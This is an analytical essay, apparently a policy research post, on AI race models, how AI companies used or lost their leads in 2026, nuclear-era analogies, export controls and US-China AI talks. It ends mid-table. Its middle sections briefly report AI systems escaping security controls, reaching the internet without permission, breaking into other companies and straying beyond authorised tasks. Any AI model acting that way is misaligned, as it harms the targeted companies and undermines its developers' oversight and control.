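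*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the US and China with growing supplies of compute. If the leader pauses, the follower takes longer to catch up than the lead's length in months, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. This supports ChinaTalk's argument about drafting. But in the paper's main calculation with a racing follower, limits on the leader's monthly risk raise the overall chance of a catastrophe, even though the leader becomes less likely to cause one. This is because the follower gains ground and is not subject to the limits. Measures that slow the follower's own research or its copying lengthen the time it needs to catch up.

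Its results also matter for agreements, because a country needs time to respond if the other secretly breaks one. As compute grows during a pause, a cheater can make the same progress in less time. In the paper's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years, and the pause stops being safe to rely on after about 19 months. Between two equal countries, an agreement holds only if a cheater would need to get far ahead before its advantage became decisive.

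Equality therefore helps a treaty only if neither side can win with a short sprint. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model bargains in which the leader shares some technology and the follower gives up the dangerous part of the race. They find that when winning is very valuable, such a bargain is possible only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is far behind poses no threat, so the leader has no reason to share. A follower that is almost level has a good chance of winning and presumably wants more than the leader would offer.

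Stafford and Trager think sharing the leader's technology works better than paying the follower to stop. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, so the follower would expect this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. This partly supports Anthropic's view that the US should bargain from strength, since the leader has something to offer. But if the American lead were so wide that China could never threaten to catch up, neither side would have a reason to keep the bargain.

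### Rivals at home

Most of these models have only two racers, either firms or states. In AI, the leader is a company with other American companies close behind it. The rule from the basic race can cover this if the leader applies it to each rival in turn and chooses the lowest of the resulting safety levels.

Suppose dropping every precaution would save a company ten months. China is seven months behind the leading American company with an enmity of 1, which would allow the leader a safety level of 0.7. An American competitor is one month behind with an enmity of 0.5, which allows only 0.2. The leader therefore chooses 0.2, and would still choose 0.2 if its lead over China grew to 24 months. If a law or an agreement reduced the enmity between the American companies to 0.1, the competitor would no longer limit the leader, which could raise its safety level to the 0.7 that its lead over China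 allows. A wider lead over China would raise the safety level only after that change. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but they mention varying it as a possible refinement and suggest merging teams as one way to make a race safer.

The danger also rises when several companies deploy their own systems. In the usual version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions also affect the risk, each side takes fewer, because it bears the whole burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than in the usual version.

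Stafford and colleagues also model a race among three competitors. Having two leaders and one follower, roughly the position of OpenAI, Anthropic and the best Chinese company, can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader when enmity and the follower's chance of winning with inferior technology are both intermediate. The three-way tie is safest when both are high, and a single leader is safest when either is fairly low. However, this version assumes that all three are equally hostile to one another, so it leaves out the main difference between an American competitor and a Chinese one.

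## What those in front have done with their lead

In the basic race model, a leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, until the lead is long enough for complete safety. The behaviour of real leaders is a rough check on this. Since 2022, a few AI companies have held something back while they were ahead of their rivals or believed they were. The United States faced similar choices over nuclear weapons between 1944 and 1961.

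### Two delays in 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. In the system card, which describes the model's risks and testing, the company wrote that it had spent eight months on safety work before the launch, partly because it feared that a race between developers would lower safety standards. Forecasters it had recruited expected a further six-month delay to reduce that danger, but OpenAI did not wait. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, so with hindsight the company could have waited much longer without falling behind China. OpenAI delayed only the release, so its researchers could keep working on new models during those eight months.

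Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022. Amodei has since said that the company held it back for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Anthropic used its small lead to be cautious and lost it, without slowing other companies down.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, since September 2023. The original rules, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

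Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explained that the old promise had applied whether or not other developers did the same. It argued that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

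An appendix still contains a narrower promise to pause that depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Under the promise, Anthropic would delay development and deployment until it could make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead".

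This rule applies the wide-lead strategy to a single company, and like the national version, it doesn't say how long a lead must be to count as significant. If Anthropic treated any lead under two months as insignificant, a three-month lead would require it to wait at most one month, and a two-month lead wouldn't require it to wait at all. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise would seldom require a long delay. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions hold, which is likely when its rivals keep their best models private.

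The appendix contains another promise to delay, which doesn't require a lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will hold its own models back until its safety measures are as good as theirs. That resembles the case for restraint between near-equals. But the promise requires strong evidence about every such competitor, so one secretive company could prevent it from applying.

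Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight of the company, must both approve any decision to proceed despite high risks mainly because rivals' models are just as risky. In an April clarification, Anthropic (2026) said that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The version of the policy adopted in July still includes the appendix on competitors.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any safety promise by an AI company worthless. The Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure, an explanation he finds oversimplified but not wrong. Lead size explains this decision better than the other company decisions, because Anthropic gave the lack of a secure lead as its reason. But a company that wanted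 fewer constraints for commercial reasons could have given the same explanation.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or slowed work at least three times in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, which Altman said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published in September, that the pause lasted two weeks for the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

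In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. The company later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks and systems it was authorised to work on.

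A comfortable lead does not explain these decisions well. That same month, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and "beating OpenAI at its own game", so OpenAI was probably not ahead of its closest rival. OpenAI's August pause also came a month after Kimi K3 cut the apparent American lead over China to weeks on one index. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might pace its development, perhaps together with other companies, though some might refuse (The Business Times, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026). He was worried about losing ground, but OpenAI had paused anyway.

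The incidents explain the pauses better, though an incident does not always lead to one. On 18 September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a hacking test in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans. Google's incident was less dramatic than the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders don't know whether the company paused anything in private.

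The US government also forced some delays on companies. Fortune reports that in the two months before late July, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. So although the Trump administration rejects a slowdown, it was willing to hold back American releases when it thought a model's capabilities were dangerous. The government did not limit development inside the companies.

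### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the decision. That makes it the best 2026 example of a company slowing down without an immediate scare, although the Hugging Face attack had already changed the debate.

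Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

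The step aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A 14-day wait uses up very little lead. If a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does, researchers who have to keep using the old model for two weeks lose between two and three days of progress. A 90-day wait would set them back 15 to 18 days. If a new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would set them back at least a week, so the rule would matter more as automated research got closer. Even so, a company with almost no lead could accept the current version of the rule.

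The six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR, an independent group that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay would give up roughly as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier. The real loss may be smaller, because a company can continue other research while it waits to start a training run.

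One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks a growing lead over China helped make the delay possible. He suggests that new defences against distillation were leaving Chinese companies behind while automated research was speeding up the American ones, so the American companies were less worried that China would catch up. This fits Tom's Hardware's report that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months. Another commenter wonders whether the pause is real, since Anthropic may just have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Outsiders cannot settle this without the company's training schedule, though evaluators working inside it might.

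Anthropic's lead over its American rivals was probably not growing. Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, Google reported that Gemini 4 Neon, the newest of its autumn models, ranked first on one index of programming agents. But other circumstances made a delay easier for Anthropic. The company had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, so it could easily pay for the "costly delays" Amodei describes (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not punish it, although other news may have moved the price.

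The politics also favoured slowing down publicly. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Senate Democrats were preparing comprehensive AI legislation. A company that wants a law to slow everybody has a stronger case if it has already slowed itself. OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Parekh notes that they specify no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

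Besides gaining time, Amodei thinks a company can use its lead to influence other developers. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which they copy Anthropic's safety practices because customers and job candidates reward those practices. He thinks this works best for the company in front, though he concedes that being in front also speeds up the whole field. On that reasoning, a company should protect its lead to keep its influence, and a long pause would waste that influence. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also draws other companies into a race to superintelligence. He doubts that the influence justifies this, since Amodei admits that a company in second place can also set an example.

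Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei first called for pacing, which suggests a less flattering motive. A slowdown that binds everyone equally keeps the leader in first place. A lead could therefore make a company more willing to support a common limit, even if it would never slow down alone.

### The atomic bomb after Germany

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, began largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. In late November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies, read a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. In his 1947 book *Alsos*, Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer that the US would not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would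 use it.

The project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left that December after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

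No other country was close to building a bomb during the Manhattan Project, but the US did not use its lead to pause, because Germany, the original rival, was no longer the main reason for the work. The US was still at war with Japan, officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, and the government had spent most of the project's $2 billion. An AI programme started to beat China could likewise acquire other reasons to continue, such as profit or military plans.

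After the war the American atomic bomb programme slackened. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to build a bomb, and by official figures the US had only 13 in mid-1947. This gives some support to the idea that a country with a secure lead relaxes, but the main causes were demobilisation, the return of scientists to universities and trouble with the plutonium reactors. The US did not use the time for safety, and apart from the Baruch Plan it made little use of it for diplomacy. Production had picked up before the first Soviet test in August 1949.

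### The hydrogen bomb

That test forced American officials to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort. Six of them thought the US should never build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the US to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They argued that the US could detect a foreign test and had enough atomic bombs to retaliate against any country that broke the pledge.

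Fermi and Rabi were in effect proposing that the US use its lead to hold back. The lead was large, since the US had about 200 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had tested one. But President Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. By one official's later account, he asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said the US had no choice. The US tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

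Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the US could safely have delayed its hydrogen bomb. Even if the Soviet Union had tested one first, he thought, the US would have caught up quickly and could have relied on its powerful atomic bombs in the meantime. But the Soviet Union would probably not have held back in return. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of stupidity. Both men could be right, because York's argument did not depend on Soviet restraint.

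Truman acted more on the change in the US lead than on its size. The Soviet Union had seemed many years away from a bomb, and its sudden test alarmed Washington even though the US was still far ahead. DeepSeek's release of R1 alarmed Washington in much the same way.

### The missile gap

In the missile race that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, American fears grew after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, because secret U-2 spy flights had found little sign of a large Soviet missile force, but he would not reveal the flights to prove it.

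In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, told reporters that he saw no missile gap. Satellite photographs confirmed this, and by September American analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. In October McNamara's deputy announced that the US was well ahead.

Kennedy had sped up missile production that spring, and he did not reverse that decision when the US discovered its lead. The US deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, though McNamara had resisted Air Force requests for many more. He said that year that the US would not have needed so large an arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. Missiles took years to build, so the government had planned for what the Soviet Union might have by the mid-1960s, and a lead in 1961 gave little reassurance about that. The same problem affects AI, since a government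 that is ahead on today's tests may worry more about a Chinese breakthrough next year.

Announcing the lead may even have made the Soviet Union more reckless. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and historians commonly say he did so partly to offset American superiority. His move resembles the follower's gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model. But he also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so the crisis is uncertain evidence that a wide lead provokes a rival.

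### Weighing the cases

In the nuclear cases, neither good news nor bad news about a rival slowed American leaders down. The work continued after they learned that Germany had no bomb, grew after the Soviet test, and continued after the missile gap turned out to be imaginary. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its work while its rivals were close, after learning that its agents would break out of a test and attack other companies. This suggests that evidence of danger from a developer's own technology does more to cause a slowdown than reassurance about a competitor.

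The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is limited because an atomic bomb cannot escape from a laboratory or hide what it is doing, so nobody asked Truman to slow down for fear of losing control of the weapon itself. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb objected to what governments would do with it. A state that feared its own AI might act more like OpenAI in August than like Truman in 1950, but no state has faced that choice.

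The timing of the company pauses is also evidence against lead size as their main cause. When the lead over China reached 14 months in the spring of 2024, no leading American company announced a pause in training. The announced pauses all came in the second half of 2026, when most estimates of the lead were well below 14 months. This evidence is weak, because the models of 2024 could not have carried out the Hugging Face attack and gave companies less reason to stop.

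None of the cases shows whether a long slowdown needs a lead over China, because every company pause so far has been short. The two-week pause in August was shorter than even the lowest estimate of the US lead, about five weeks, and Anthropic's six-week delay was about a fifth of the long-run average lead. A company can delay that long whether the US lead is wide or narrow. A year-long delay would be longer than the average lead, and nobody has tried one. A lead may therefore still be necessary for a long slowdown, even though the Manhattan Project shows that it is not sufficient.

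Anthropic's promise to pause when it has a significant lead could provide a better test. METR found that the company's progress had doubled in speed, which suggests that a highly capable model may be near, although METR measured only well-specified tasks and compared progress with the previous year, not with 2018 to 2024. If Anthropic builds such a model first, it will have to say whether its lead is significant, and evaluators with access to its unreleased models will be able to check part of the answer.

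## How lead forecasts are used to argue for export controls and for talks with China

Companies decide how much of a lead to use for safety work, but governments have more influence over how long the lead is. Washington can restrict the chips China gets, or it can try to persuade Beijing to slow down as well. Advocates of each policy cite forecasts of the lead, often the same ones.

The safety argument for export controls is that Chinese developers with fewer chips have less compute and fall further behind, so American developers can then slow down. Anthropic's *2028*, which forecasts a 12 to 24 month lead under tighter controls, makes most of this argument. Many supporters of controls care only about the lead. They want China to have weaker AI because they fear its military and police, and their case would stand even if nobody used the lead for safety.

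### Whether controls leave China with fewer chips

The evidence is strongest for the claim that export controls limit China's computing power. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also cannot mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. Executives at leading Chinese developers blame export controls for their shortage of compute, and one at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

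US policy has been less consistent. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is less powerful than its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), buyers had to pass checks, a US laboratory had to test the chips, and Nvidia could ship China no more than half the quantity it sold to American customers. The government also collected a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

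Few H200s reached mainland China. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowance of up to 100,000 chips each outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

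Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), says that China had largely refused deliveries of the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. Beijing wants its technology companies to buy Chinese chips. So in 2026 Beijing probably did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China, and the American dispute over the sales had little effect on Chinese compute.

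Renting chips abroad made more difference. In October 2023 the US banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that it was unclear whether the rule covered a data centre in, say, Malaysia that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

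In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers of these chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H200 chip rates just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them, while a leading training cluster has 100,000 chips or more. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too.

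The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS used to advise companies that export law did not cover computing sold as a service. BIS had also asked Congress for the power to regulate such services, which suggests it doubted that it already had it. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

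Smuggling is harder to measure. The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. This supports earlier claims by US officials about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But the fingerprints identify the chip, not its location, so a company that rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia would presumably leave the same traces as one that smuggled them into Shenzhen.

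### Jensen Huang's case against controls

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of strict controls, argues that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a disservice to our country" for American technology companies to give up the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Trump made a similar point in November, when he said he wanted to sell China only older chips, but that if America sold none, the Chinese would "make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

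If Huang is right, controls lengthen the lead now and shorten it later. Suppose they add three months to the lead until 2030, but a stronger Chinese chip industry takes six months off it after that. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI in 2028 would accept this trade-off, but someone who expects it in 2035 would not. Much of the disagreement over chips is therefore about when very powerful AI will arrive. Anthropic's support for controls is consistent with its forecast that such AI will arrive by 2028.

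The H200 affair damaged Huang's case that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on them, because Beijing pushed its companies towards Chinese chips while American ones were on offer. The Chinese cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes also dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. But $2.4 billion of licensed sales in a single quarter shows that Chinese companies still buy Nvidia's products when their government lets them.

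Huang has a commercial interest, and in November he resigned over an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services reportedly suspected of working for China. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think anyone had compromised national security. The scandal strengthened the supporters of controls, although it doesn't affect whether his argument is right. He returned as chief executive on 23 November with Trump's help, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

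### What the disputes are worth in months

Forecasts of the lead usually combine the effects of several policies, which hides how much each one contributes. A rough breakdown is possible using IFP's rate of a little over three months per doubling of compute and its estimates for rented chips (nearly a quarter of China's supply), smuggled chips (a fifth) and distillation (6.5 months). The H200 row assumes that the chips waiting in Hong Kong would raise China's compute by half. That figure is invented and probably too high.

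| Change | Effect on the US lead |
|---|---|
| All foreign rental stops | About 1.3 months longer |
| All smuggling stops | About 1 month longer |
| China admits 600,000 H200s | About 2 months shorter |
| All distillation stops | About 6.5 months longer |

If the US completely stopped rental, smuggling and distillation, a seven-month lead would grow to about 16 months, which is within Anthropic's range. If it blocked only half of each, the lead would be about 11 months, just below that range. More than two-thirds of the possible gain would come from ending distillation, yet Congress and the press have argued mainly about chips.

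The US government has done least about distillation. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that White House officials accused Chinese developers of distillation after Kimi K3 came out, and that the government published a cybersecurity warning in September. But the government took no action against Chinese open-weight models and exempted them from its confidential framework for reviewing new models. IFP wants the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies to help American companies defend themselves, which would still leave much of the work to the companies.

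Cutting off rented chips would also widen the lead sooner than banning sales would. A Chinese company loses rented chips as soon as its supplier cuts it off, but it keeps the chips it has bought or smuggled. A ban on sales widens the lead only gradually, as American companies add new chips and Chinese companies cannot. A policy that takes three years to work is of little use to someone who expects the critical period in 2027 or 2028.

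Estimating a lead in months from an advantage in chips is therefore plausible but imprecise. Compute affects capability, and Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". The size of the setback depends on IFP's rate, on enforcement, and on how quickly Chinese developers find other ways to save compute. Anthropic argues that better methods are no substitute for chips, because developers need chips to discover those methods.

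### Does a narrowing gap show that controls have failed?

Chinese officials and state media often call the export controls futile, and each strong Chinese model seems to confirm this. If China is only a few months behind the US after four years of controls, the controls cannot have achieved much.

The inference leaves out what would have happened without controls. At IFP's rate, a five-month lead might have been less than two months if China had had twice the compute. The controls were in force both when the lead reached 14 months in 2024 and when Kimi K3 reduced it to about five, so neither figure shows whether they work.

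Advocates of controls attribute the narrow gap to loopholes. If the fingerprint study is right, leading Chinese models owe some of their quality to chips that the controls were meant to deny them, which suggests that chips matter and that enforcement was poor. This reply is partly fair, but controls work only if the US can enforce them, and after four years of loopholes, a forecast that assumes strict enforcement needs some justification.

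Both sides can also fit almost any lead, whether four months or 14, to the policy they already favour, in which case their conclusion does not depend on the forecast. Supporters of controls can cite a wide lead as proof that the controls work, or a narrow one as a reason to tighten them, as Amodei did after DeepSeek's R1. Opponents can say that a wide lead makes sales safe, or that a narrow one makes controls pointless.

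A better test would state in advance how the lead should change. If the cloud rule adds 1.3 months to the lead, the change is too small for the usual measures to detect. The US also tightened the rule just as American companies were hiding their models' reasoning from copiers and Nvidia was halting its H200 shipments, so a longer lead in 2027 would not show which of the three caused it.

### From a longer lead to more safety

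The last step is the weakest because it depends on a decision that nobody has promised to make. BIS justified the November rule on grounds of national security and closing a loophole in existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Its announcement did not mention time for safety work. Bessent, whose Treasury Department wrote the rule with the National Security Council, told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies "to continue at the frontier". Frudd (2026) quotes him adding, "We must stay ahead."

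Suppose the cloud rule lengthens the lead by 40 days. If the government wants a fixed margin over China and will give up any lead beyond it, all 40 days could go to safety. If it uses a quarter of any lead for safety, as in Amodei's 2025 example of six months out of 24, the rule adds ten days for safety. If officials want the longest lead possible, it adds none. The rule's value for safety depends far more on how the government intends to use the lead than on whether the rule lengthens it by 30 days or 50.

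A law could tie widening the lead to using it, for instance by tightening chip controls and limiting automated AI research in the same bill. IFP comes closer to this than most. One of its seven groups of recommendations is meant to extend the lead to give the US "more time and leverage", and others would prepare the government to manage automated research. But the recommendations are separate and different agencies would carry them out, so Congress could adopt all the measures that widen the lead without any that use it.

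### Two opposite arguments for talks

Forecasts of both wide and narrow leads are also used to argue for talks with China. Anthropic thinks talks are most productive when the US is far ahead, so its forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead is partly a forecast of US leverage. Others argue that if the lead is narrow, the US cannot slow down alone for long and so needs an agreement.

On 8 September, Bessent argued against pausing by saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, uses the same premise to argue for talks with China. It points out that his objection would lose its force if China agreed to slow down, and it wanted the two governments to test that possibility at their AI talks that month.

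A forecast of the US lead can help estimate how much an agreement with China has to cover. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If the lead is 18 months, the US wants to stay three months ahead, and China slows down only if it agrees to, then the US could slow down by up to 15 months on its own, and an agreement would have to cover anything longer.

| US lead | Delay the US can afford alone | Delay that needs China's agreement |
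|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 17 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | None |

A longer lead reduces the US need for a treaty with China but increases its power to obtain one. To delay for 18 months with a four-month lead, the US would need China's agreement for almost the whole period and would have relatively little to bargain with. With a 24-month lead, it would have a strong bargaining position but would not need a deal for a delay of that length. Need and bargaining power are more nearly balanced at a lead of about a year, which would cover half the delay.

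Timing is a problem for the argument that the US should negotiate from strength. The longer US lead that Anthropic forecasts would arrive in 2028 at the earliest, if Washington adopts the right policies. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could do enormous damage within six to twelve months. A government that shared his fear and waited for the lead to grow before negotiating would still be waiting when the danger came. This may be why Anthropic already supports talks with Chinese experts, even though it expects later talks to achieve more.

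Both arguments largely leave out what Beijing wants. In late August a post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which observers took as a statement of China's terms, set two conditions for talks. The two countries should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should first show that its rules bind its own companies. Neither condition refers to the size of the lead. The Center for American Progress thinks the US already meets most of the second, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. It also notes that Washington has held back American models while leaving Chinese open-weight ones alone. If CCTV's terms were sincere, regulating American companies might help the talks more than extending the US lead by a few months.

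### What the 2026 meetings produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the May summit, the two governments planned new boards on trade and investment, and they then prepared for talks on AI. Their teams discussed AI during economic consultations shortly before the September summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

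In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also created a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, to discuss risks and benefits. The Greek site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The announcement does not make clear whether OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, would have counted.

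Bessent suggested the dialogue might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). On 10 November he said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

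It is unclear whether the first exchange took place by November, as planned. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But the Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention a separate session between officials. The governments may have held one quietly or treated the summit as the exchange. If there was no separate session, the most detailed part of the September agreement missed its first deadline.

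The main result from Shenzhen was an understanding that people should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Neither government included this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details. This was at least a change of tone, since he had been reluctant to add guardrails in September. He told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

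The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the September talks, which give a rough standard for judging the outcome.

| Proposal | Public result by late November |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed in September, with few details |
| A shared definition of a genuine security threat | None announced |
| A regular working group on pacing | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with no stated mandate on pacing |
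| A commitment to publish research on alignment and control | None announced |
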